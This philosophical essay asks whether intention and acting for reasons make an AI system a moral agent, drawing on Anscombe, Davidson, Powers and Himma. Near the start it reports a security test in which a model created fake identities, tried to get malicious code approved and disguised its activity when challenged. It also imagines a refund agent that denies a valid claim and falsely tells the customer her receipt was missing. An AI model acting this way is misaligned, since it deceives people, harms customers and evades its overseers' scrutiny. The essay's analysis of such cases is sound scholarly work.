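# Does Moral Agency in AI Require More Than Intention and Acting for Reasons?

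## Intention, reasons and moral agency: the classical account

A moral agent is something whose actions can be morally right or wrong and which, on most views, can be responsible for them. Adult human beings are the standard example. A thermostat is not a moral agent, nor is a newborn baby, and philosophers disagree about corporations. Since the middle of the twentieth century, much English-language philosophy has approached the subject by first asking what makes something an action at all. The usual answer, the classical account, is that an agent acts when it does something intentionally and its own reasons cause it to do so.

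Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the account raises a question its originators did not have in mind. Are intention and acting for reasons enough to make an AI system a moral agent, or does moral agency also require something else, such as autonomy or an understanding of why wrong acts are wrong?

This question was mostly hypothetical until recently, but it has become practical because companies now deploy language-model agents, which are large language models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The system makes many decisions during a long task, and some of them cause harm that nobody ordered. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a security test, reported by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not released. In pursuit of its goal,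 the model researched the people who maintain a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie also cites incidents reported by Anthropic and OpenAI in which systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions, and observes that nobody has ascribed these actions to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the test.

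Such stories do not show that the systems are moral agents, and may show only that somebody was careless. But it is hard to say who should be held responsible for a harm without some view of who, if anyone, did it.

### Behaviour, action and agency

A fire burning a log, a cat stalking a bird and a woman telephoning her bank are all active in some sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses contrasts like these to distinguish action from behaviour more broadly. Behaviour is whatever a thing does, including what a thermostat does when the room cools. Action is a special kind of behaviour, but it is difficult to say what kind. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. A sleeper whose arm goes up because someone tickles her, for example, has not raised it.

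Agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes what it calls the standard conception, on which agency is the capacity to act intentionally, but it leaves room for simpler kinds of agency in simpler creatures. Most people use "moral agency" in a narrower sense. For example, a cat that kills a bird may well be an agent, but few people think it does the bird an injustice.

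A moral patient, by contrast, is something that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Whether an AI system can do wrong is therefore a separate question from whether we can wrong it. Fourie would also distinguish legal agency from moral agency. A corporation makes contracts and answers for them in court, whether or not it can be morally blameworthy.

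### Anscombe and the question "Why?"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe noticed that we speak of intention in three ways. We express an intention for the future, we do things intentionally, and we act with a further intention. In *Intention* (1957), she described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, rightly calls this approach "strikingly social", since the test is a question that one person puts to another.

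Only some "Why?" questions ask for a reason for acting. In the passages from Anscombe that the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reproduces, someone asks why you knocked a cup off the table, and you reply that you thought you saw a face at the window and it made you jump. That explains the accident but gives no reason for acting. If someone asks why you killed a man, "He killed my father" does give a reason, although it also mentions something in the past. We therefore cannot tell a reason from other explanations by whether it refers to an earlier event. Anscombe conceded that asking what the relevant sense of "Why?" is amounts to asking what a reason for acting is. Defining either in terms of the other would be circular, so she instead collected the answers that show the question does not apply.

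Someone who answers "I was not aware I was doing that" rejects the question "Why?". The question also does not apply to involuntary movements, such as the spasm one sometimes has when falling asleep. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts the question but has little to offer in reply. Still, Anscombe argued that if this were the only answer anyone ever gave, intentional action would not exist, so there must be some chains of reasons.

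The first of these answers depends on how one describes the action. A man sawing a plank may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is oak, that it belongs to Smith, or that the saw is squeaking. His one action is intentional only under some descriptions. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man works the pump that supplies a house, having been told that someone has poisoned the source. He moves his arm, pumps water, fills the cistern and poisons the people inside. Each description after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. He is also casting a shadow on a rockery and beating out a rhythm, but he may well say that he was unaware of doing either.

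Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional refers to some extra feature it has when it is performed. She also denied that an inner act of intention settles what a person is really doing. If she is right, someone who looks for an intention inside a machine may be looking in the wrong place.

Anscombe thought that agents can say what they are intentionally doing without looking to see. She called this knowledge without observation, or practical knowledge, and explained it with a shopping list, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the book's famous comparisons. A man goes round the shops with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but if both include butter and the man has bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his list and the shopper's is in what he bought. An agent's knowledge of his own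 action is like the shopper's list, because it sets the standard for what happens rather than reporting it.

Anscombe herself raised an obvious objection. If a man directs a building project without seeing it, and the builders ignore his orders, in what sense does he know what is going on? The American philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out a related problem. A man who tries to make ten carbon copies as he writes may be making all ten intentionally while knowing only that he is trying. Davidson kept a weaker requirement, that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description.

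### Davidson and reasons as causes

Many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that to give someone's reason is to make the action intelligible by fitting it into a pattern, which is different from naming its cause. Davidson argued against them in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in Davidson (2001), *Essays on Actions and Events*. He accepted that reasons make actions intelligible, but denied that they could do so without also being causes.

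Davidson's central notion is the primary reason, which consists of a pro attitude and a belief. A pro attitude is anything that inclines the agent towards actions of some kind, from a settled moral principle to a passing urge. The agent need not judge the action worth doing. A man may, for example, have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. Davidson then laid down two conditions.

1. A pair of states is a primary reason for an action, under a given description of it, only if the agent favours actions with a certain property and believes that this action, so described, has the property.
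2. The primary reason for an action is its cause.

The first condition draws on Davidson's idea that reasons rationalise an action, in the sense that they show there was something to be said for it from the agent's point of view, rather than excusing it. The condition also mentions a description because a reason for an action under one description may not be a reason for it under another. If I flip the switch, turn on the light, illuminate the room and unknowingly alert a prowler, I perform one action with four descriptions. My wanting light gives my reason for flipping the switch, but not a reason for alerting the prowler.

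The second condition is needed because a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason. The *Action* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would give him a reason to go, but suppose that he went for the haircut. Davidson claims that only a causal difference can make this true, namely that the desire and belief about the haircut caused the trip and those about the soda did not. Without that difference, we could say that Larry went and that he wanted a haircut, but not that he went because he wanted one.

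Opponents who explain action by its purpose reply that counterfactuals can identify the agent's reason. If Mary would not have eaten the asparagus had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it even if it had been tasteless, then health was her reason and taste was not. This test picks out the right reason, but a causal theorist will ask what makes such counterfactuals true if no cause does. The opponents answer that the action's own purposive structure makes them true, which may only label the problem without solving it.

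Two other objections to the view that reasons are causes bear on machines. A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's targets, argued that if desires cause what we do, then each of us is the helpless victim of what goes on inside us. Davidson answered that some causes have no agent behind them, including the states that, because they are reasons as well as causes, make certain events free and intentional actions. If Davidson is right, the fact that an AI system's outputs have causes doesn't show that it isn't an agent, since human actions have causes too. Others objected that causes require laws and that we have no laws about reasons. Davidson replied that we can be certain a rock broke a window without having a law that predicts which blows will break which windows.

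He thought agents could be wrong about their own reasons. A poisoner might wish both to spare Charles pain and to be rid of him, and sincerely cite the first wish when the second was what led to the poisoning. Davidson also did not take his two conditions to define acting for a reason, because a reason can cause the right movement in the wrong way, for example by making the agent so nervous that the movement happens.

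In "Agency" (1971), Davidson extended the account to things we do unintentionally. He argued that a person is the agent of an event if what he does is intentional under at least one description. If I spill my coffee on purpose, spilling it is my action. It is also my action if I spill it by intentionally emptying a cup that I think holds tea. If I spill it because you jiggle my hand, it is not my action. Mistakes count as actions too, because someone who misreads a sign is intentionally reading it and trying to get it right. Davidson remarked that we typically mention a person's intentions to excuse or justify what he did, and his agency to accuse him.

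Davidson later admitted that his early theory had a gap. It explained acting with an intention, but not intending to do something one has yet to start, as when I intend to write a review of a book I haven't opened. Michael Bratman made this kind of intention central to his 1987 account. In the *Action* entry's example, I want clean teeth and believe that I must go to the dentist to get them, but I stay at home until I intend to go. The intention adds a commitment, which settles what to do, controls conduct and supports planning over time. A desire, however strong, does none of this by itself. Davidson also came to hold that intentions do not reduce to desires and beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports that most later work has followed him.

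The classical account is thus something of a composite, and Anscombe would have accepted only part of it, since she denied that intentions cause the acts that carry them out. It is also, so far, an account of action and not of morality. As Fourie points out, it suits Kantians and utilitarians equally well. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the tradition excluded every AI system of the day because such systems get their representations from their developers. But that conclusion needs a theory of what mental states are, which the two conditions do not supply.

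### Kinds of reason

The word "reason" has been used in several senses, which an example from Alvarez (2008) helps to separate. You need iron, and that is why you eat more spinach. Your need is a normative reason, a consideration that in fact counts in favour of eating spinach. In this case it is also your motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which you eat it.

Now suppose that a clerk at the laboratory swapped two labels and your iron is normal. You no longer have that normative reason to eat spinach. Your motivating reason is still that you need iron, although this is false. The clerk's mistake helps to explain why you are eating spinach, but you don't know about it, so it plays no part in your thinking and is merely an explanatory reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, some philosophers, called perspectivists, would say that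 a reasonable false belief can give you a normative reason, but on the usage adopted above it cannot.

Davidson's primary reason is a pair of mental states, whereas a motivating reason is a consideration, so the primary reason does not fit neatly into this scheme. We can largely reconcile the two by saying that the states represent the consideration. When you eat in light of your need for iron, that need is the consideration, and your belief that you need iron and your wish to stay healthy together cause you to eat.

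### The refund agent

In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses a language-model agent to settle refund claims. The agent reads each claim, looks up the order, applies the shop's written policy, pays or refuses, and writes to the customer. The shop has also given it a monthly target for total payouts. Late in the month, a customer asks for a refund for a kettle that arrived cracked, and she encloses the receipt that the policy requires. Her claim is valid, but the agent denies it and tells her that the receipt was missing. No employee told the agent to refuse valid claims or to write anything false.

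The natural verbs, "denies" and "tells", may already beg the question, since both ordinarily describe actions. A follower of Anscombe would ask whether "Why did you do that?" applies, and under which descriptions. The agent produced some text, refused a claim, refused a *valid* claim, kept payouts down and wrote something untrue. If it had somehow overlooked the receipt, the answer "I was not aware of that" would mean that the question did not apply to the last description, and the untruth would be a mistake and not a lie. On Davidson's view, a misreading would still be an action, provided the agent was reading and aimed to read correctly. Anscombe's follower would also ask whether the agent could say what it was doing without checking its own log, the way the detective has to check the shopper's basket.

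On Davidson's account, we would first ask whether the agent had a pro attitude towards keeping payouts low and a belief that refusing this claim would do so. A target in the agent's instructions is not yet an attitude of its own. Davidson did count public and private goals among the pro attitudes, but only so far as we can interpret them as attitudes of the agent. We would then ask whether the attitude and belief caused the refusal. The agent may have had the target as a reason and yet refused because letters of this kind so often mention missing documents. That pattern would then be only an explanatory reason for the refusal. Following Bratman, we would also ask whether the agent had already settled on a plan to stay under the target, which the refusal carried out.

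The receipt was in the file, so the agent had no normative reason to refuse on the ground that it was missing. A missing receipt could have been the agent's motivating reason only if the agent believed the receipt was missing. If the agent did not believe this, the letter gave the customer a reason that the agent had not acted on.

Suppose that the agent aimed only at the target, and that the customer's loss was a known side effect. Anscombe considered a similar case, in which a man pumping water knows that it is poisoned but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She held that this reply does not give the kind of reason that would make the poisoning intentional, but she also asked whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. The *Intention* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds instead that a man who goes on pumping for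 his pay, knowing about the poison, poisons the household intentionally even though he does not intend their deaths. On that view, an agent could wrong the customer intentionally while aiming only at its target.

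## The argument that intention and causally effective reasons are enough

Davidson's two conditions specify when an agent has acted for a reason, but neither concerns right or wrong. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) argued that moral agency requires very little more. He defined a moral agent as anything that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. Powers had future computers in mind and declined to guess when they would arrive, but he saw no reason in principle why a computer could not meet this definition.

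### Powers's argument

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, set the argument out in steps. Slightly simplified, they are as follows.

1. A computer can have internal intentional states.
2. Those states make up its reasons for acting.
3. An agent's reasons for acting cause its actions.
4. An agent whose reasons cause its actions is acting from its own reasons.
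5. A computer that acts from its own reasons, with morally relevant effects on moral patients, is a moral agent.

In this argument, a state is "intentional" if it is about something, as a belief may be about the rain. An intention to do something is only one example. Powers thought that every designed object has a little of this "aboutness". A shovel's handle has its shape because the designer had human hands in mind, and an error message means something to whoever reads it. He called this intentionality external because it comes from makers and users. The argument depends on internal intentional states, which belong to the computer itself, because otherwise the reasons would be the designer's.

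Powers illustrated the idea with a machine that kills a man, Jones. The machine has one representation of where Jones is standing, another that he is to be killed, and a third that commands lethal force. If these states cause the killing while the software is working normally, he thought, we would be tempted to attribute moral agency to the computer as a whole. If an electrical surge had caused the killing by switching some of the computer's circuits, we would not. He drew the same contrast between a man who strikes Jones because he wants him dead and a man who trips while carrying something heavy.

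Powers argued only that a computer could have internal states of this kind. Whether any computer does is a question for the philosophy of mind. Because human beings are material things, he saw no necessary ingredient of agency that a machine must lack. He granted that nobody will find a reason by inspecting circuits, but the same is true of neurons. A neuroscientist may learn a good deal about a man's odd behaviour from a brain scan without learning what his reasons were. Powers also said he could think of no evidence we could have that a computer's internal states are *not* meaningful to it. This argument is weak, because we may have no such evidence about a pocket calculator either, and that is hardly grounds for thinking it has reasons.

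An obvious objection is that programmers put the representations in the computer. Powers replied that a child comes to have reasons of its own even though its parents supply its genes and many of its lessons. The comparison shows that an agent's own reasons can come from outside it, but not that anything similar happens in a computer. Powers offered it only as a sketch of an answer.

Powers rejected an easier route offered by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that we take an "intentional stance" towards a thing when treating it as having beliefs and desires helps us predict what it will do. Saying that the refund agent wants to stay under its target, for example, may help us predict its decisions late in the month. Powers read this stance as a merely pragmatic way of ascribing agency, and he needed states that really are the computer's reasons and really cause its behaviour.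 We could have predicted Larry's trip to the barber from either of his two wishes, but only one was his reason for going.

Powers was also unpersuaded by arguments from the importance of the work that computers do in war, finance or medicine. He compared the people who deploy them to an employer filling a completely new position. An applicant may have held many important jobs and have amazing skills, but still be unable to do this one. One might add that a pacemaker does vital work, yet nobody considers it morally to blame for what it does. Powers also worried that such appeals to efficiency can put computers into jobs before they have the moral discernment those jobs require.

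### Toddlers, dogs and mosquitoes

Toddlers and dogs can meet Powers's definition of a moral agent, though hardly anyone thinks they are moral agents. A toddler might bite her brother because she wants the toy truck he is holding and believes that biting him will make him let go. Her desire and belief cause the bite, they are her own, and they make sense of it from her point of view. The bite also hurts her brother, who is a moral patient. A dog that snaps at a child to keep its bone meets the definition in the same way.

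This view is also common among people who write about machines. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats infants and complex sentient animals as intentional agents but not moral ones, and suggests that AI systems could belong in the same category. Brey (2014) describes moral agents as a special kind of agent. We expect normal adults to have a developed capacity for moral reasoning and to use it, and we still hold them accountable when they act immorally.

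Powers wrote that it would be very strange to call small children moral agents, because they lack the rational capability for full agency, although he supposed that they have intentional states. He made the remark to show that not every moral patient is a moral agent, but it is awkward for him because his definition doesn't include rational capability. Either small children are moral agents or the definition is incomplete.

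Porter raised a similar objection using the example of a mosquito that gives malaria to a sleeping person. She held that no acceptable definition of a moral agent should apply to the mosquito, but that Powers's does, because a mosquito also has internal states that are its reasons for acting. Of the three animals discussed here, the mosquito seems to me the least troublesome for Powers, since he could deny that it has reasons at all.

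 It may only have reflexes. A dog is harder to dismiss in this way, and a toddler harder still.

A defender of Powers might read "to cause harm or benefit" as requiring that the agent *aim* at harm or benefit. That would exclude the mosquito, which is after blood, and the dog, which is after its bone. But it would still include a toddler who bites out of spite, and it would exclude an embezzler who gives no thought to his victims. It would also exclude the refund agent if that agent pursued only its target. Powers probably intended a wider reading, since elsewhere he required only that behaviour caused by reasons have morally relevant effects on patients.

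A defender of the definition could instead accept the result and say that the toddler does wrong, although nobody should blame her. This position is reasonable, but it depends on a distinction between doing wrong and being responsible, and neither intention nor acting for reasons provides that distinction.

### The climber who lets go

Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen, and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief would have given him a reason to let go, and they caused his hands to open, yet he did not let go intentionally. As Brewer puts it, although the climber has a reason for what happens, that reason is not why it happens.

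Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, distinguishes chains that go astray before the agent has done anything from chains that go astray afterwards. The climber's case is of the first kind, since the climber did nothing intentionally. For the second kind, Keil takes up the example of a poor marksman who intentionally shoots at a man and misses, but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death.

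We can construct a similar case for a machine. Suppose the refund agent records each decision on a form, and the shop's engineers have preset the decision box to "refuse". The agent wants to keep payouts down and believes that refusing the kettle claim would help. It goes over this prospect at such length that it reaches its text limit before deciding anything. The form goes out unchanged, with a standard letter about missing documents. The agent's desire and belief caused the refusal and would have justified it from the agent's point of view, but the agent did not refuse the claim.

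Powers set aside malfunctions such as electrical surges, but here the software did exactly what the engineers built it to do. The case also shows that we learn little from finding that the payout target influenced the result. The target would have influenced the result whether the agent had acted on it or had merely run out of room while thinking about it.

The classical reply is that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", but it is difficult to say which way that is. Replacing the climber's desire with an intention does not help, because forming the intention to let go may also unnerve him. Another proposal is that events must follow the agent's plan. Keil objects that events always depart from our plans a little, and that plans leave out most of what happens. He compares plans to novels. Flaubert does not tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so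 there is no fact about whether she has one. Similarly, the marksman's plan included nothing about pigs, so what the pigs did could not contradict it.

Other philosophers have appealed to what is normal. Alvin Goldman thought it fair to leave the details of normal causation to neurophysiology, and David Armstrong compared the deviant cases to a computer that reaches a result by something other than standard computing practices. Keil replies that there are no right or wrong ways of bringing things about in nature. The side effects of a medicine, for example, are simply the effects nobody wanted. The appeal to normality works no better for real computers. They have specifications, but these describe what the engineers intended, and in the case of the preset form everything went according to specification.

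Myles Brand proposed that nothing may come between the mental cause and the beginning of the bodily movement. Keil finds this too strict, since something does come between them in many ordinary intentional actions. The condition would be even harder for a language-model agent to meet, because its decisions commonly pass through several other programs before they take effect.

The climber has surely lost control of his hands. But Keil, following John Bishop, points out that a causal theorist cannot appeal to control without explaining it. The theory was supposed to explain what it is for an agent to do something, and controlling one's hands is already something an agent does. Bishop tried to explain control in terms of whether the behaviour would have been different if the intention had been different, but Keil thinks this requires more than Davidson's theory provides.

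Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action, and Keil defends him. A complete list of conditions would amount to a strict law connecting reasons with actions, and Davidson believed there are no such laws.

In one respect, "in the right way" adds no new distinction. Anyone who says that a climber let go *because* he wanted to be rid of his partner already means that the want was his reason for letting go, and the phrase only makes this explicit. We can usually leave the phrase unexplained when we talk about people, because we recognize the cases when we see them and the climber can tell us that he didn't mean to let go. We have much less evidence with a machine, so we need to explain the phrase there, and the most likely explanation is some notion of control that Davidson's two conditions do not contain.

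Even a perfect explanation of the toddler's bite would not change whether she is a moral agent. Her desire for the truck caused the bite in the way desires ordinarily cause actions.

### Himma's further conditions

Now suppose the refund agent does refuse the claim, in the normal way, because it wants to keep payouts low. Suppose also that it cannot see anything wrong with this. It has the customer's name and order number and predicts that she will complain, but it cannot represent her loss as a reason against refusing. It acts for its own reasons and harms a moral patient.

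On Powers's definition, this agent is a moral agent. So is the machine that kills Jones, although its three representations include only his position and his fate, not that his death would be bad. Yet Powers also predicted that computers would act on *moral* reasons, recognise and value other beings, and acknowledge them as moral patients. An agent blind to every moral consideration could do none of this. If these are requirements, they exclude the refund agent, but Powers's definition does not include them.

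Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, makes the additional requirements explicit. He begins much as Powers does, by treating agents as intentional beings that perform acts. People and dogs are therefore agents, but a tree is not, because growing leaves is not an act. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, summarises Himma's account of agency as requiring an intentional state that causes a performance, and notes that a highly sophisticated computer could satisfy it. For Himma, however, moral agency also involves being accountable for what one does, which takes two further capacities.

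One requirement is the capacity to choose freely, which means at least that the agent must be the direct cause of its own behaviour. Himma imagines that A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry, and says that B has not freely chosen what he then does. This is also a problem for Powers. B may want to hurt someone, believe that a punch will do it, and throw the punch for that reason. B would then meet Davidson's conditions, but we would still be inclined to excuse him.

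The other capacity is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma divides into four abilities. A moral agent must have an adequate understanding of concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp basic principles, such as that one may not intentionally harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must recognize the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that a gun is loaded and pointing at someone's head. And it must apply the principle correctly in paradigm cases, recognizing, for example, that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person. His 2009 definition, which *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) quotes, also lists the capacity to deliberate about what one ought to do. Himma thinks that all of these presuppose consciousness, but one could accept the list without agreeing with him on that.

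These conditions give the expected answers about the dog, which has no moral concepts, and about the toddler, who may know the word "naughty" but be unable to apply it to much. They also let us distinguish the blind refund agent from a callous clerk, who can see that the customer has a valid claim and that cheating her would be wrong, but doesn't bother to think about it. Because Himma requires only the capacities, the clerk is still a moral agent, and we blame him for not using them.

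Coeckelbergh finds the account hard to apply. He cites young children and criminals diagnosed as psychopaths as difficult cases, and he doubts that we could ever establish whether a being, natural or artificial, is free and conscious. In practice, he argues, we hold other people responsible based on how they appear to us, without first examining their minds. He may well be right about our practice, but this gives little support to Powers, whose definition also depends on inner states that we cannot observe. And we can be mistaken about a person's freedom even when we have only appearances to go on.

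### Could the reasons be moral ones?

A defender of the classical account could also reply by restricting which reasons count. A moral agent would then be something that acts for *moral* reasons, and the account would not need to mention any further capacity. Porter draws a similar lesson from the mosquito example. She grants for the sake of argument that Powers's computers have intentional states, but concludes that they still lack moral reasons. Davidson could hardly object to including moral reasons, since he counted settled moral principles among the pro attitudes.

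Whether intention and acting for reasons are enough depends partly on what makes a reason moral. A reason might be moral simply because it in fact matters morally, as a child's crying does. In that sense, a dog that leaves its dinner to lie beside a crying child because the child is crying acts for a moral reason. Porter proposes that a system would be acting morally if it sacrificed some of its own goal to help a moral patient, having learned to do so without anyone training it to. Her example is a self-driving car that leaves its best route to stop beside a person lying on the pavement and calls an ambulance. Her proposal could also include simple animals, and she says she would be happy to call a mosquito a moral agent if it could learn to put others first in this way. Her position is consistent, but anyone who starts by denying that dogs are moral agents will want a stricter criterion.

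On the stricter reading, the agent must take the consideration *as* a moral one. It must help the child because it sees that it ought to, or at least see that the crying counts in favour of helping. This would exclude the dog. It would also require the agent to have some moral concepts and to recognise when they apply, so the condition about reasons would bring back Himma's requirement that the agent know right from wrong.

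On either reading, the restriction has an odd result for wrongdoing, because people seldom do wrong for moral reasons. A clerk who refuses a valid claim to earn a bonus is acting for money. If moral agents had to be acting for moral reasons, he would not be a moral agent when he cheated the customer. The natural correction is to require that a moral agent be *able* to act for moral reasons, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. But this is no longer a condition on the reason that caused the action. On Davidson's account, the clerk refused the claim because he wanted the bonus, and that explanation leaves open whether he could have been moved by the fact that the customer was owed her money.

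## Whether AI systems have intentions

So far, we have supposed that the refund agent had whatever attitudes each example required, such as wanting to keep payouts down. We cannot suppose this about a real language-model agent, so before asking whether its wants caused the refusal, we need to know whether it has any. Two people may agree on every fact about how the software works and still disagree about whether it wants or intends anything, because they have different theories of what wanting and intending are.

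### Interpretivism

Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Goldstein and Levinstein name Dennett and Davidson as prominent examples in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a 2026 article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Davidson required reasons to be causes, but his theory of what attitudes are starts from the behaviour they make sense of rather than from anything inside the head.

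On this view, beliefs and desires are defined in terms of each other. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. So unless the refund agent believes that refusing claims will help it stay under its target, its refusals late in the month are not evidence that it wants to.

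Semler (2025), in the Oxford dissertation *On Artificial Moral Agency*, considers three standards for how well ascribing attitudes to a thing must explain its behaviour. If the ascription only has to be possible, a volcano qualifies, since we can say it erupts because it wants to spew lava. If the ascription must be indispensable, as Christian List says it is for corporations, even human beings may fail, since we could in principle explain what they do by their neurons. Semler therefore requires that the ascription be useful, which means it must add something to the explanations we get from what Dennett called the physical stance and the design stance. The physical stance predicts behaviour from the laws of nature, and the design stance predicts it from what a thing was made to do. An alarm clock fails this test because we can already predict it from the design stance, and crediting it with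 a wish to wake us adds nothing.

Semler argued that the chatbots of the time were more like the alarm clock. When a chatbot makes up a fact, its training data and its way of generating text explain the error better than a false belief or a desire to deceive would. She also relied on experiments by McCoy and colleagues, who gave language models a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The models decoded messages better when the answer was a common phrase than when it was a grammatical but unlikely one. They were also better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Anyone who thinks of the models as text predictors would expect these results, but asking what the models believe about ciphers does little to explain them.

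Semler also uses the game of twenty questions, an example from Shanahan and colleagues. A person playing the game picks an object and then answers questions about it. If a chatbot takes this role and we ask it to generate its final answer again, it names a different object that also fits everything it has said, so it seems not to have had a particular object in mind.

Goldstein and Levinstein agree that this instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent, one wanting to win at chess and another wanting to write a poem, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the variation. Semler rejects both replies. She finds it implausible that a prompt alone could turn a non-agent into an agent, and she sees no independent evidence of a stable goal.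 We do have such evidence for the actress Lupita Nyong'o, who behaves very differently from film to film but also gives interviews outside her roles.

Semler's answer to the idea of separate agents is weak on interpretivism's own terms. If attitudes are a matter of patterns in behaviour, and a prompt produces the pattern, it is hard to see what else an interpretivist could require. It would be enough if this agent, given the shop's instructions, kept finding ways to stay under the target when circumstances changed. We wouldn't also need to know the underlying model's general desires.

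Newer agents cast doubt on other parts of her case. She reported that models struggled to use tools, and she thought a genuine agent would have to keep learning after release. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a goal into subgoals, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. An interpretivist can naturally say that such an agent believes something about the state of the code and intends to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein still think the question is open, partly because users set the agents' goals and partly because each session starts without any memory of earlier ones. The first reason doesn't show that agents lack intentions, since employees often get their goals from others too. The second no longer applies to all agents. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, describe systems that remember earlier sessions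 and start subtasks themselves.

A better reason for doubt is that an agent's training, the shop's instructions and the customer's messages may conflict, with no settled order of priority among them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds it useful to treat language models as having beliefs, and points out that only something with beliefs can deceive. But it adds a practical difficulty, which is that what a model appears to believe changes easily with context, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. If an auditor describes a refund agent under pressure to cut costs, the model may simply act out that role.

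### Representationalism

Representationalists hold that a system believes the receipt is missing only if it has an inner state that represents the receipt as missing and functions as a belief. Behaving as if the receipt were missing is not enough.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) set out two conditions for an inner state to represent something: it must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information. The state must also be able to misrepresent the thing. If both flies and bees trigger a state in a frog's brain, we need a reason to say that the state represents flies and is sometimes wrong, rather than that it correctly represents flies-or-bees. The usual answer is that the state has a function, acquired through natural selection or learning.

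The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The information was there, but the model might not have been using it. To test this, the researchers edited the internal activity to flip the disc on a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

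Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world. In their view, the models' inner states carry information, affect what the models produce, support something like ordinary reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent. They also hold that training has selected these states, much as evolution selected ours.

Semler disagrees, partly because a model trained on text may have no connection to what the text is about. She cites an example by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a very clever octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns to imitate one of the islanders, but when the other islander needs to make a weapon from the materials at hand, the octopus cannot help because it has encountered only words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages,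 as scientists do about things too small to see.

Others think later training supplies the missing connection, because people then rate a model's answers for accuracy. Semler objects that this training follows the raters' preferences, which may differ from the truth. But natural selection also favors what is useful, which may differ from what is true. Toads have visual states that respond to any small, dark, moving object because such states helped their ancestors catch flies, and we do not infer from this that toads represent nothing.

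Semler's complaint that the evidence is thin is stronger. One study seemed to show a model reasoning about what makes something a mop, but it tested only mops, pencils and whistles. Even the Othello model seems to rely on many local rules of thumb. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, which makes it very unlikely that the probes had found the model's beliefs. Some of Semler's other evidence is out of date, however. She cited failures at arithmetic as a sign of shallow shortcuts, but Millière and Buckner describe models that solve advanced competition problems with valid proofs, although the same models may fail on trick questions.

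Even a perfect representation of the board would not be an intention. The Othello model learned to predict legal moves, and Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that it plays out future moves to find a win. Anscombe's shopper and the detective following him may have identical lists, but only the shopper's list guides what he buys. Likewise, a state inside the refund agent that tracks the month's payouts might only record them. To count as a want, it would have to lead the agent to do whatever keeps the total low. To be an intention in Bratman's sense, it would also have to settle what the agent will do, so that the agent did not decide afresh with every claim.

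Lindsey and colleagues found something a little closer to this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model composes verse, features for a rhyming word become active before it writes the line that leads up to that word. These features represent something the model has yet to do and help bring it about, which makes them a very small plan and more than a record.

Goldstein and Levinstein think these questions will be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretivists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model. For now, they accept that the models have representations but leave open whether the models have intentions. Semler denies that the models have either representations or intentions.

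### Original and derived intentionality

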